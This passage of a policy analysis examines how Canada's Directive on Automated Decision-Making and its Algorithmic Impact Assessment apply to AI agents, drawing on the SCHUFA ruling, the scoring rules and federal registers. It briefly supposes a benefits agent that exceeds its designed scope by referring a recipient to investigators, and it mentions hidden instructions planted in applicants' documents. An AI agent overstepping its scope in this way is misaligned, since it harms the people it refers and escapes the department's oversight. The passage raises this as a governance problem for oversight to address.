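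The government's privacy and security rules still apply to this agent. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) also calls for security controls against risks specific to agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal paper on agents, notes that the UK's privacy regulator has warned about systems with access to more personal data than they need. A clerical agent can have this problem as easily as one that recommends refusals. The directive would add a published assessment before launch, but a questionnaire about decisions probably would not have revealed the weakness. Security testing seems more likely to find it.

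The third agent has no fixed list of steps. A manager gives it access to benefit recipients' accounts and asks it to clear a backlog of their messages. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines an agent as a system in which a language model determines the actions, their order and their number at run time, so two runs of the same task may take different paths. This agent mostly answers questions and updates addresses, but then it finds a payment that looks too high and refers the recipient to investigators. Launching an investigation is an administrative decision, so the agent has at least contributed to one, which the department never expected it to do.

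The directive suits this agent poorly because the department has to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires the department to update the assessment when a system's functionality or scope of use changes, but nobody changed this agent's software or access. The agent's scope of use arguably changed when it made the referral, but an update after that would come too late for the person it referred.

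TBS's guide to agents recommends considering them only when "decision boundaries are explicit" and warns that they can drift beyond their designed scope. A department that followed this advice would probably not launch the agent, or would remove its ability to refer people. If a department goes ahead, the safer approach under the directive is to treat the agent as in scope if anything it could do with its access could support an administrative decision. This would cover many general-purpose assistants, but a department that found the duties too heavy could reduce the agent's access.

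The number of steps therefore has little bearing on whether an agent is in scope. The benefits agent takes eight steps and is probably covered, while the field checker can do serious harm with one email and remain out of scope. The larger gap is harm that occurs outside any decision. A separate problem with the run-time agent is that the department may discover the decision only after the agent has contributed to it.

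More steps give an agent more opportunities to cause harm and can make it harder to establish who was responsible for a particular outcome. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) argues that agents often shift responsibility from individual decisions to ongoing processes.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether an early step in a process could itself count as a decision. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong.

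SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The CJEU identified three conditions for the article to apply:

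- there must be a decision;
- it must be based solely on automated processing;
- it must have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

On the first condition, the CJEU reasoned that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a credit score, because the GDPR does not define the word and one of its recitals says a decision "may include a measure". The second condition was not in dispute, because SCHUFA generated its scores automatically. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. It concluded that when a score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

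The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ's right to information about automated decisions would not have applied to SCHUFA. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

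The directive already covers a benefit score, even if an officer makes the final decision, so Canada does not need this reasoning for step 6 of the benefits agent. The CJEU had to call the credit score a decision because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

SCHUFA is more relevant to step 4. Suppose the department closes the file almost every time an applicant does not answer a request for a document. The request would then largely determine the outcome for those applicants, much as a low score did for people seeking loans. The comparison is imperfect because a credit score evaluates a person and a request for a birth certificate does not, but it supports treating the request as part of the decision rather than as routine correspondence.

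### Whether to stretch "decision" this far

The main argument for a broad definition is that people need protection where the outcome is actually determined. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reads SCHUFA as covering many AI scoring services, even when a human elsewhere nominally makes the decision. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after SCHUFA, an organisation can comply with the EU AI Act's human oversight rules and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. A narrower definition would let an organisation avoid its duties by adding an employee who almost always accepts the result.

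But coverage then depends on how people use the output. Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision and noted that the CJEU relied on the referring court's account of how heavily lenders depended on the scores. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* predicted that credit agencies would ask lenders for assurances that they did not rely heavily on the scores. That would be an easy way to avoid Article 22, and applicants would have trouble checking whether the assurances were true.

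A department deploying an agent similarly cannot know before launch how closely officers will follow its recommendations. TBS warns that under workload pressure, employees may come to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions. If coverage depended on how much officers relied on an agent, the same agent could come into scope after a busy month without any change to its software. The directive's broader word "assists" avoids this problem because nobody has to measure that reliance.

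The CJEU's concern about a gap is also weaker inside government. In SCHUFA, one company calculated the score and another refused the loan. A federal department usually both operates the benefits agent and makes the decision, and the directive holds a named official accountable for both. The concern would be stronger if a vendor ran the scoring and refused to tell the department how it worked.

If the definition covered every state-changing action, a department might have to notify applicants and explain itself each time the agent moved a file or updated an address. The extra information would not necessarily help applicants. Privacy Laws & Business (2025) describes a later CJEU ruling about the credit company D&B, in which the court held that describing every step of an automated decision in detail would not be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Calling the field checker's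 data leak a decision would also do little for the victims, who need the department to contain the leak and warn them rather than reconsider an application.

A Dutch court found another way to protect people in a case about SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that submitting a risk report about someone had a significant effect, though not a legal one. It considered that effect when deciding whether the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but did not rule on whether the report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision.

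For the benefits agent, it is better to treat steps 4 and 8 as part of the series that leads to a decision, which TBS's existing wording allows. Leaks and accidental closures need rules based on what an agent can do, because a broader definition of "decision" would either miss them or apply the wrong duties to them.

European privacy regulators are moving partly in this direction, although they still work within laws about decisions. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) reports that the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) applies the rules on automated decisions when an agent's actions significantly affect individuals. On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on a draft update to its guidance on those rules. Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI* describes the draft as relevant to systems that rank people or refuse them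 something, though not specific to agents.

Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* says that Spain's regulator also addresses when an agent's actions may amount to automated decisions. The organisation that deploys the agent remains responsible for its processing of personal data, however independently the agent acts. The French regulator has been more tentative. Its July 2026 note with the country's AI and Digital Council explores where autonomous systems might strain the GDPR, but Inside Privacy's *Automated Decision-Making* says the note does not set firm expectations or announce new guidance.

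Some recent scholarship starts from the system or its actions instead of a single decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article about government agencies' use of AI, proposes a dossier recording a system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A material change to the model would trigger new procedural requirements. This trigger would help with a redesigned benefits agent, but not with the run-time agent, which made a new kind of decision without any change to its model.

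*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. Its recruitment example is an agent that ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. The paper treats all three tasks together as high-risk under the AI Act instead of separating the ranking from the scheduling.

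Nannini and colleagues say a provider's first task is to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The benefits agent's list would include the document request and the file closure, whether or not anyone had classed them as decisions. The field checker's list would show that software meant to look for empty boxes can also send email. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. The Canadian directive has no comparable rule for an agent whose actions a department cannot list in advance, and TBS's advice against using such an agent is only guidance.

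## How the impact assessment scores a system, and when it must be redone

Once a department accepts that the directive covers a system, many of the department's duties depend on the system's score on the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). When the score is near a threshold, a one-point difference can determine whether a person sees an applicant's case.

### How the points add up

The AIA produces a raw impact score, which measures risk, and a mitigation score, which measures what the department is doing to control that risk. The table compares the current tool, as the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) describes it, with the version that followed the 2023 amendments.

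| Area | Questions, 2023 version | Maximum points, 2023 version | Questions now | Maximum points now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 16 | 27 | 10 | 22 |
| System | 1 | 0 | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 2 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 10 | 44 | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **51** | **126** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
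| Other mitigation | 32 | 44 | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **34** | **46** | **41** | **77** |

Data and impact account for 107 of the 169 risk points. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information, how sensitive it is and how many sources it comes from. The impact questions cover how long the effects of a decision could last, whether the department can reverse them, and how badly they could affect someone's rights, health or income.

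### The 80 per cent threshold

The AIA does not subtract the mitigation score from the risk score. It applies an all-or-nothing rule:

- if the mitigation score is below 80 per cent of its maximum, the final score equals the raw impact score;
- if the mitigation score is 80 per cent or more, the final score is the raw impact score minus 15 per cent.

A department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points to reach the 80 per cent threshold for the deduction. It gets no deduction with 61 points, and points above 62 don't increase the deduction. Because the deduction is 15 per cent of the raw score, it removes more points from riskier systems, such as 22.5 from a raw score of 150 compared with 9 from a raw score of 60.

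The tool then converts the final score to a percentage of 169, which determines the level. TBS gives the bands in whole percentages and does not explain how it treats a score such as 50.3 per cent, so the point ranges below assume ordinary rounding. The safeguards come from the 2023 text, except where the table marks a proposal from the fourth review.

| Level | Percentage | Points out of 169 | Notice to clients | Explanation | Final decision |
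|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25 | 0–43 | None; plain-language notice (2024 proposal) | General, published | System may decide alone |
| II | 26–50 | 44–85 | Plain-language notice | Given to each client whom the department refuses | System may decide alone |
| III | 51–75 | 86–127 | Notice that also points to a published explanation (2024 proposal) | More detailed, including the main factors and how officers used the output (2024 proposal) | A human |
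| IV | 76–100 | 128–169 | As for Level III | As for Level III | A human |

The level also determines how much peer review the system needs and who must approve its launch.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90, which is 53 per cent of the maximum. With 61 mitigation points, its score stays at 90 and it falls in Level III, so a human must make the final decision. With 62 points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it falls in Level II, so the department may let the system decide alone.

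With the same rounding, the deduction can move a system with a raw score of 86 to about 100 from Level III to Level II. It can move one with a raw score of 128 to about 150 from Level IV to Level III, which would then need approval from the head of the department instead of the Treasury Board. The deduction never moves a system by more than one level, and a system with all 169 risk points would remain at Level IV.

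There is a reasonable case for rewarding mitigation, because a department that has tested its data for bias and keeps good records probably runs a safer system, and the deduction gives it a reason to do that work. But the deduction also lets a department remove one safeguard, an officer's final decision, because it has others. Many of those others are records and consultations, and an audit trail can show that the system wrongly refused an applicant only if someone looks at it.

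TBS states that only a new AIA can change a system's level, and that carrying out the safeguards required at that level does not. This is consistent with the deduction for mitigation, but oddly, it means a department could put the Level III safeguards in place, count some of them as mitigation in a new AIA, and come out at Level II.

### Checking the formula on a pay assistant

Public Services and Procurement Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* confirms how the rule works. It covers a prototype AI assistant for reducing the backlog of federal employees' pay problems. The assistant gathers information about a case, compares it with the department's procedures and recommends steps to the pay staff, who make the decision. The department completed the assessment at the design phase, using version 0.10.0 of the tool.

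The assistant had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 37. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the maximums for that version were 126 and 46. The mitigation score was therefore 80.4 per cent of its maximum, which qualified the assistant for the deduction. A score of 36 would have been 78.3 per cent, too low to qualify. Taking 15 per cent off the raw score of 54 gives 45.9, which the assessment shows as 46. That is 37 per cent of the maximum raw score, which puts the assistant at Level II.

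The raw score was 43 per cent, which is also Level II, so the deduction did not change the required safeguards. That level, which ArriveCAN also received, would have allowed the assistant to decide cases without staff, although the department did not plan this.

One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, for an employment insurance model, shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score was only 63 per cent of its maximum, too low for a deduction, so the final score stayed at 30. This was 24 per cent of the maximum and put the model in Level I, which requires no peer review or notice to clients.

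The pay assessment also lists the points for each answer. Questions about data accounted for 31 of the 54 risk points. The assistant received four points for using several data sources, four for taking data from a connected device and four for interfacing with other IT systems, but only one for having "little to no impact" on people's economic interests.

That last answer is surprising for a system that helps decide pay cases. The department justified it by saying that the test used synthetic data (artificial records made to resemble real ones). This explains why the test was unlikely to hurt anyone, but the question was about the effects of the decision. The department also rated the impact on health and well-being as moderate, partly because the assistant would make work less stressful for pay staff. That answer added two points instead of one, so an expected benefit raised the assistant's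 risk score.

These answers probably did not affect the level. The answer about recourse is more worrying. The department reported no planned or established process for clients to challenge the decision and received no points for that question, but it still qualified for the deduction. Every level requires departments to tell clients about recourse, so a low score here would not have excused the department from doing so. But the result shows that a project can lack a basic protection and still earn enough mitigation points elsewhere.

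### Where the weights come from

TBS says it weights each question by how much risk the question introduces or mitigates. Kaye interviewed two of the officials responsible for the tool, Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, for *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*. She reports that TBS sets the points by judging how significant a question is compared with the others. Using personal data adds points, for example. Hall described the score as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the level of risk.

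This is a sensible way to start, but it relies on the judgment of the people who designed the tool. TBS's description of the scoring does not explain why the threshold is 80 per cent, why the deduction is 15 per cent, or why an interface with another IT system counted for twice as much as a moderate effect on someone's health. Kaye also warns that such scores can create risks if people misread them or use them without enough guidance.

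The 2023 changes mainly concerned a department's reasons for automating. Bitar and colleagues reported that the government had not always had a clear need for the AI it was interested in, and that automation was attractive because it was popular as an innovative solution. An internal survey for 2019-20 had found that about 80 per cent of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects under way. Bitar and colleagues proposed asking departments to justify automation and explain how they would confine a system to its purpose. They based the idea partly on the Privacy Commissioner's principles for COVID-19 contact-tracing apps, which call for the apps to be necessary and proportionate.

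Version 0.10.0 therefore included questions about what client needs a system would meet, whether the department had considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not launch the system. The third review also led to a question about barriers for people with disabilities. The questions about purpose make a project easier to criticise, but they had little effect on the pay assistant's score because the written explanations and the answers about effectiveness and alternatives carried no points. The department also selected "use innovative approaches" as one of its reasons for automating.

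The 2025 changes were larger. In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wanted a clearer and more thorough questionnaire, and its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the full text. Departments must now consider whether any data could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postal code might for race. They must also report whether they have tested the system with clients who have different disabilities, and how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

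The revision put more weight on how a system works, raising the system area from no points to 17 and the algorithm area from 6 to 15. The impact area, which covers a system's effects on people, gained ten points, but its share of the total fell from 33 to 31 per cent.

TBS also moved or dropped some questions. In version 0.10.0, having a process for granting and revoking access to the system earned a mitigation point. The question about that process is now in the system area, where points raise the risk score, so lacking one presumably counts as a risk. TBS dropped the question about whether the stakes of the decisions were very high. It also dropped the question about whether humans could override the system's decisions, which had earned the pay assistant two points, but kept the one about logging overrides. The ability to override may have become a requirement instead, since TBS proposed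 in 2024 that humans should be able to override decisions even where the system is allowed to decide alone.

Because of these revisions, raw scores from different versions are not comparable. Another of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, also for employment insurance, shows a raw score of 27 and Level II, a higher rating than the model that scored 30 received. A score of 27 out of 126 would be Level I, so the department must have used a version with a lower maximum.

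### How far to trust the result

Departments score their own systems. A senior official must now approve the AIA, and TBS can ask for supporting documents. But Deshaies told Kaye that departments do not have to work with his team, although the assessments tend to be more robust when they do. He said quality had improved over five years but remained uneven. IT departments had often completed the early assessments, and he doubted that technical staff alone could judge legal questions or effects on human rights. TBS has since written a guide to make the answers more consistent.

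A team can also see how each answer affects the result. The Government of Canada's online *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, version 0.10.0, told users that their answers stayed in their own browser and that they could run the tool as often as they needed. This helps with planning because a team can find out early that a design would need a human decision-maker. But a team with 61 mitigation points could also look for one more. Adding a real safeguard to get that point would be harmless, but it would be hard to detect if the team had just described an existing safeguard more generously.

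Peer review should catch some of this. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Complete the review checklist* prompts reviewers to consider whether errors in the AIA point to a different impact level. But peer review is required only at Level II and above, so if a department wrongly rates a system Level I, no outside expert has to check the rating.

The rule for unknown answers makes departments more likely to underrate a system. TBS tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but on risk questions it makes a system look safer because the department lacks information. A department that buys a commercial language model, for example, may not know who collected the training data or what biases it contains. The 2025 questionnaire partly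 addresses this by adding an "unsure" option to two questions about training data and requiring the department to explain its uncertainty, though the published text does not make clear how many points that option carries. It would be safer to give unknown risks the highest score until the department finds the answer.

Only one scored question is about the decision itself. The department ticks the categories that apply, such as social assistance, immigration or employment, for up to 8 of the 169 points. Many of the 20 impact questions also concern the decision's effects, but they are hard to answer well because they assume one answer fits the whole system. With the benefits agent described earlier, a wrongly delayed file may be easy to fix, while a wrongly refused benefit could leave someone homeless, yet the department has to choose one answer on whether the effects are reversible. TBS could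 improve this by telling departments to answer for the worst plausible effect.

Adding the points together creates a deeper problem. A system that received every available point for project, decision and impact would have a raw score of 82, or 49 per cent, which is Level II. In practice, such a system would almost certainly use personal data and gain enough points to reach Level III, but it could then qualify for the deduction and drop back to Level II. The scoring rules set no minimum level for a system whose decisions could have a very high impact on someone's rights or health. Requiring at least Level III after a single answer of "very high impact" would protect people better than adjusting the weights of individual questions.

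### What the questionnaire asks about agents

TBS did not write the AIA with agents in mind, and the 2025 questionnaire has no question about which tools a system can use. The closest is a yes-or-no question about whether the system will interface with other IT systems. The answer would be yes whether an agent can only read a benefits database or can also change the records, and whether it connects to one system or twenty. In version 0.10.0, a yes added four points, and nothing in the form suggests that further connections would add more.

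The list of capabilities comes a little closer. It includes automating workflows, and its description of risk assessment covers systems that may "in some cases trigger specific actions", but a department does not have to say which actions. The options for the type of model also fit poorly. A department has to say whether its model is generative, and the examples given are linear discriminant analysis and naïve Bayes, two old statistical methods for sorting things into categories. Both are generative in a technical sense, but an official choosing a language model would probably not recognise it from those examples.

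The questionnaire includes a question on whether there is a process to "grant, monitor, and revoke access permission to the system". This most naturally refers to which employees can use the system. It could be stretched to cover what the system itself may open or change, but a department could truthfully answer yes while giving its agent an administrator's password.

The impact assessment has no questions about an agent's spending limit or what happens when the agent reaches it. A department that let an agent issue emergency payments would still have to consider the effect on people's economic interests, and might give a higher rating if the agent could pay out $50,000 instead of $50. The assessment also has no questions about limits on how many messages an agent can send or how long it can run unattended.

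The assessment also doesn't cover sub-agents, to which a main agent passes part of a task. The department reports who developed and configured "the system", which works if one supplier built everything. If the main agent sends documents to another company's agent for translation, the answers about sharing personal information should show that a third party receives them, but not whether the second agent can take actions of its own or pass the work on again.

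Some of the existing questions would still be useful. One is whether the system could be a target for malicious actors, which gives a department reason to consider hidden instructions in applicants' documents. Others are whether a non-automated alternative exists if the system fails, whether the department monitors changes in performance, and whether the audit trail identifies the version used for each decision. But the audit questions concern the system's recommendations, decisions and "key decision points", so an audit trail could satisfy them without recording that the agent emailed an applicant or changed an address.

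A conscientious department could fill many of these gaps in the written answers. It has to describe the system's role and explain how it will confine the system to clients' needs, and it could also list every tool and permission there for peer reviewers to examine. But if the benefits agent gains the power to close files after an officer has decided, it might well get the same score as before. TBS could make the AIA much more informative about agents, without redefining what counts as a decision, by adding a few scored questions about whether a system can change records, contact people or spend money.

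### When a department has to do it again

The questionnaire's wording changes from what the department will do, at the design phase, to what it has done, in the second assessment before launch. A department can therefore earn mitigation points at the design phase by promising to keep an audit trail, but it should lose those points in the second assessment if it hasn't built one.

The rules on updating the AIA have become stricter. Under the 2021 text (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021), a department had to update it only when the system's functionality or scope changed. The 2023 text added scheduled reviews, and the current subsection 6.1.3 also requires approval of the updated version. Scheduled reviews matter because a system can become riskier even if its software stays the same, for instance when a recession leads many more people to apply for the benefit it handles.

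TBS does not set an interval for reviews. It suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, those that affect many people, and those whose surroundings change quickly. It also suggests aligning reviews with the department's regular monitoring. This flexibility makes sense for a range of systems, but without a maximum interval, a department could schedule reviews so far apart that they have little effect.

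The pay assistant, for example, was reassessed early in its life. According to the Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2024), the department released one version of the AIA in April 2024, when it began testing on synthetic data, and another that August, when it began testing on production data. The second version was important because the department had used the synthetic data to justify several low impact ratings in the first.

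The Government of Canada's scope guide lists significant modifications that can end an older system's exemption. A department that makes one of these modifications to a newer system needs a new AIA to find out whether more safeguards apply. It may also have to update its privacy and security assessments, legal advice and analysis of effects on different groups.

Subsection 6.1.3 of the directive refers to changes in functionality or scope, while the guide refers to significant modifications and excludes maintenance and minor retraining. A department could reasonably use the guide to decide what counts as a change in functionality. Where the two conflict, it should follow the directive, because the guide only explains the directive.

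### An agent that gains a tool or a new model

The table applies these rules to possible changes to the benefits agent. Neither the guide nor the directive discusses these cases, so the answers are inferences from their wording.

| Change | New AIA needed? | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can now send letters and close files | Yes, because it has a new function | Possibly none if an officer still decides |
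| It starts handling a second benefit | Yes, because it delivers another service | Depends on the second benefit and its clients |
| It can now read another department's records | Probably, because it can do a new kind of check | May rise if the data is more sensitive |
| Its payment limit rises from $50 to $50,000 | Unclear, because the function is the same | None, unless the department rates the economic impact higher |
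| The supplier fixes a security flaw | No | None |
| The supplier replaces the underlying model | Yes, if the agent's capabilities or functioning change significantly | Probably little or none |

A new tool is the easier case. If an agent could only draft letters and can now send them, its functionality has changed on any ordinary reading, and the department has to review the AIA. But the official responsible for the AIA might not hear about the change until the next scheduled review. Giving an agent a tool may take an administrator a few minutes and involve no new software, so it can look like routine account management. A department could prevent this by requiring that official's approval before anyone extends the agent's access.

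Even if the department redoes the assessment correctly, the score may not change. The agent already interfaced with other systems, so that answer stays the same, as does the type of automation if an officer still makes the final decision. The department would then keep the old safeguards, although the agent can now send a mistaken refusal to an applicant. The review would still be worthwhile if it led someone to ask how to stop or correct such a letter, but the questionnaire would not directly prompt that question.

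A change of model is harder to classify. If a supplier switches to a new model, that could count as an upgrade, which requires a new AIA, or as something closer to routine retraining, which usually does not. The supplier may describe the new model as faster and cheaper, while the agent becomes more likely to infer that two records belong to the same person. The department has to test the new model before it can tell whether the change is significant enough to require a new AIA.

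The department also has to know that the change happened. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers could replace it without the department installing anything. Three of the mitigation questions would help, since they cover logs of changes to the model, controls on those changes and the version used for each decision. But a department earns points for these answers towards a threshold of 62, which it can reach without answering yes to all three. The Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal would separately require departments to obtain and safeguard every released version of a system's software components. Departments could then compare the old and new models directly, though a supplier that sells access to a model over the internet may refuse to hand over a copy.

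As with the new tool, the score may not change. Both models would probably be commercial, probabilistic and hard to explain, and they would use the same data for the same decision. Even if the old model recommended refusing 10 per cent of applicants and the new one recommends refusing 20 per cent, most of the scored answers would be the same. The exception is the question about differences in performance between groups of clients, which could reveal a problem if the department repeats its tests instead of copying its previous answer.

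The most useful safeguard would therefore be a test that the department runs whenever the model changes. It could keep a fixed set of past or invented applications and compare the agent's recommendations, the letters it sends and the records it alters before and after the change. Small differences would support treating the change as maintenance, and large ones would require a new AIA. Suppliers may update their models several times a year, and if every update required a full reassessment, officials could end up approving nearly identical forms as a formality. The comparison would take more technical work at the start, but it would give the department evidence for deciding whether a change is significant.

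## What departments have published, and what happens when they do not

A department must post its AIA on the Open Government Portal before a system goes live. The portal is the easiest place to check whether departments follow the directive, although it lists only the systems they decided to assess.

### From one assessment to 22

By early 2021, almost two years after the directive took effect, departments had submitted only one AIA, and it came from the Treasury Board. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, which took the figure from *The Globe and Mail*, suggested that compliance could be a problem.

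The number published reached two during 2021 and five by the third review. Bitar and colleagues, who worked on the directive at TBS, offered several explanations for the low number. The directive covered only systems developed or procured after April 2020, and many departments had moved staff to the pandemic response. Some institutions might not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered.

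These explanations are plausible, but part of the argument is circular. Bitar and colleagues wrote that departments had been relatively slow to automate administrative decisions, and cited the low number of published AIAs as evidence. The number would be just as low if departments had automated many decisions without assessing them. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how many systems were in use, and TBS had no list of them at the time.

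Some of the first five AIAs also appeared after their systems had launched. TBS had encouraged departments to publish earlier, but the directive set no deadline until the 2023 amendments, so publishing one after launch was not necessarily a breach.

Departments had published 22 AIAs by August 2024, according to *AI Governance on the Ground*, a report by the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum (2024). Nearly half concerned systems used by the immigration department, IRCC, which leaves about 12 from all other institutions. Even if each of those came from a different institution, more than 80 of the roughly 97 institutions under the directive had not published any.

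Many of those institutions are small and may have had nothing to assess. IRCC decides a huge number of applications and has faced years of questions from Parliament and the press about its software. Its large share probably reflects its workload and the scrutiny it receives more than unusually risky systems. But it seems unlikely that so few other departments were using software to help decide who gets a benefit, a permit or a job.

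### Why 22 out of 409 is not a compliance rate

In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first AI Register, a public list of federal AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems on it, which belonged to 42 institutions. Dividing the 22 AIAs by the 409 systems gives about 5 per cent, which looks like a very low rate of compliance.

Comparing the two counts doesn't give a compliance rate, because they are more than a year apart and a system can be on the register without needing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

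| Why a listed system might have no AIA | Evidence in the register | Breach of the directive? |
|---|---|---|
| It is not in production | 44 per cent of systems are in development | No |
| The institution is exempt | The Canada Revenue Agency lists a tool for detecting fraudulent transactions | No |
| It plays no part in an administrative decision | Departments list translation and coding assistants | No |
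| It predates April 2020 and has not changed significantly | Depends on each system's history | No |
| The department wrongly judged it out of scope | None | Yes |
| The department knew it was in scope and did not assess it | None | Yes |

The register also omits some systems that the directive can cover, because it lists only AI, while the directive can also apply to hand-written rules. A department could therefore have several in-scope systems and no register entries.

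A rough calculation shows how much the number of AIAs required depends on the missing information. Das and colleagues found that 39 per cent of the listed systems, about 160, were in production. If a tenth of those were in scope, the government would have needed about 16 AIAs, fewer than it had published by August 2024. If half were in scope, it would have needed about 80. It would then have been far short of that number even if it had published many more AIAs in the year after August 2024.

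Personal information offers a way to narrow this down. About 21 per cent of the listed systems use it, which is roughly 88 systems, and another 100 or so entries do not specify their data practices. A decision about an individual almost always requires personal information, so most of the in-scope systems are probably in these two groups. (A decision about a business might not require any.)

Narrowing the list further by removing tools meant for employees would be a mistake. These tools make up 86 per cent of the register, and they can still affect the public even though only employees use them. Employment and Social Development Canada, for example, has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who assess employers' requests to hire foreign workers. Only officers use it, but partial automation is in scope under the Government of Canada's guide.

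Das and colleagues also cite a separate tracking project at Western University, in which only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools (about 12) had a publicly available government assessment. They do not say how many of the 303 fall under the directive, so this percentage has the same weakness.

The government could calculate a real compliance rate fairly easily by adding two fields to its register. The main fields, as Das and colleagues list them, cover such things as a system's purpose, users, status, developer and data sources. One new field would state whether the directive applies, with a reason if it does not, and the other would link to the AIA. IRCC's own list already includes part of this added information, so outsiders can see that its test of scope is narrower than TBS's.

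The register may improve, since the OECD describes it as an early version with basic features, released to gather feedback. The government assembled it from existing sources, including AIAs, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. This was quick, but it makes the register a poor way to find systems that departments haven't disclosed. A system that its department never assessed and nobody asked about could be missing from those sources too.

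### What the register leaves out about each system

Das and colleagues wanted to know how many of these systems there are and what people can learn from the register about responsibility for them. They first counted entries by institution, status, developer and other fields. They then analyzed the descriptions using ADMAPS, a framework for studying algorithms in public agencies. ADMAPS covers the algorithm, the administrative process around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. One researcher did the initial coding, and all four settled disagreements through discussion.

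The researchers did not calculate how often separate coders would have agreed. The percentages reliably describe the register because they come from its own fields, but the patterns in the descriptions depend more on the researchers' interpretation.

In these descriptions, departments write at length about what the software can do and how much time it should save, but they rarely explain how they train employees to interpret the results or recognise mistakes. They acknowledge uncertainty in some entries, such as those for legal research tools on trial, and stress accuracy or speed in others. According to one entry, a tool that verifies identity documents for social insurance numbers works "when certain criteria are met". The entry does not discuss poor images or new kinds of fraud.

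The best example is Fuzzy Search, which the Canada Border Services Agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system on the register, and ranks possible matches. But the register contains almost nothing about what officers do with a flag. A traveller who shares a name with a smuggler would care more about whether an officer may ignore the match or has to pull her aside than about which matching technique the software uses.

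Das and colleagues argue that registers are "instruments of ontological design", meaning that a register shapes what people regard as an AI system and who they think is responsible for it. If the form has a space for capabilities but none for human judgment, readers will tend to see a reliable tool when they might otherwise have seen a decision they could contest.

This view has some merit, but the study cannot establish how many of the omissions were deliberate. The government compiled the register from documents written for other purposes, which may explain some of the gaps. Employees may also have received training that the register does not mention. Das and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the register, not how departments use the systems.

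The directive already requires some of what Das and colleagues found missing. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat called for documentation on a system's design and functions at Level II and for training courses at Levels III and IV. A completed AIA also covers recourse, audit trails and the system's role in the decision. A short register entry would be adequate if it led to a long assessment. But Das and colleagues found few signs of completed AIAs in the register, which is a more serious problem than its short descriptions.

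They also point out that Chinook, IRCC's much-criticised processing tool, does not appear in the register by name. Whether IRCC left it out deliberately or listed it under another name, they treat this as an example of how definitions determine what the public can hold to account. A simpler explanation is that the register covers AI, and IRCC has always maintained that Chinook contains none. The practical complaint is still fair, because someone who has read about Chinook in the news and searches for it should find at least a line explaining why it is not there.

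### Peer review before launch

Since departments complete their own AIAs, peer review is the main outside check before a system at Level II or above is put into use. Under the Government of Canada's guide, reviewers should have at least five years of relevant work experience, though a department can accept a mix of education and experience instead. Relevant fields include machine learning, statistics, ethics, privacy and public policy. Reviewers also need the appropriate security clearance.

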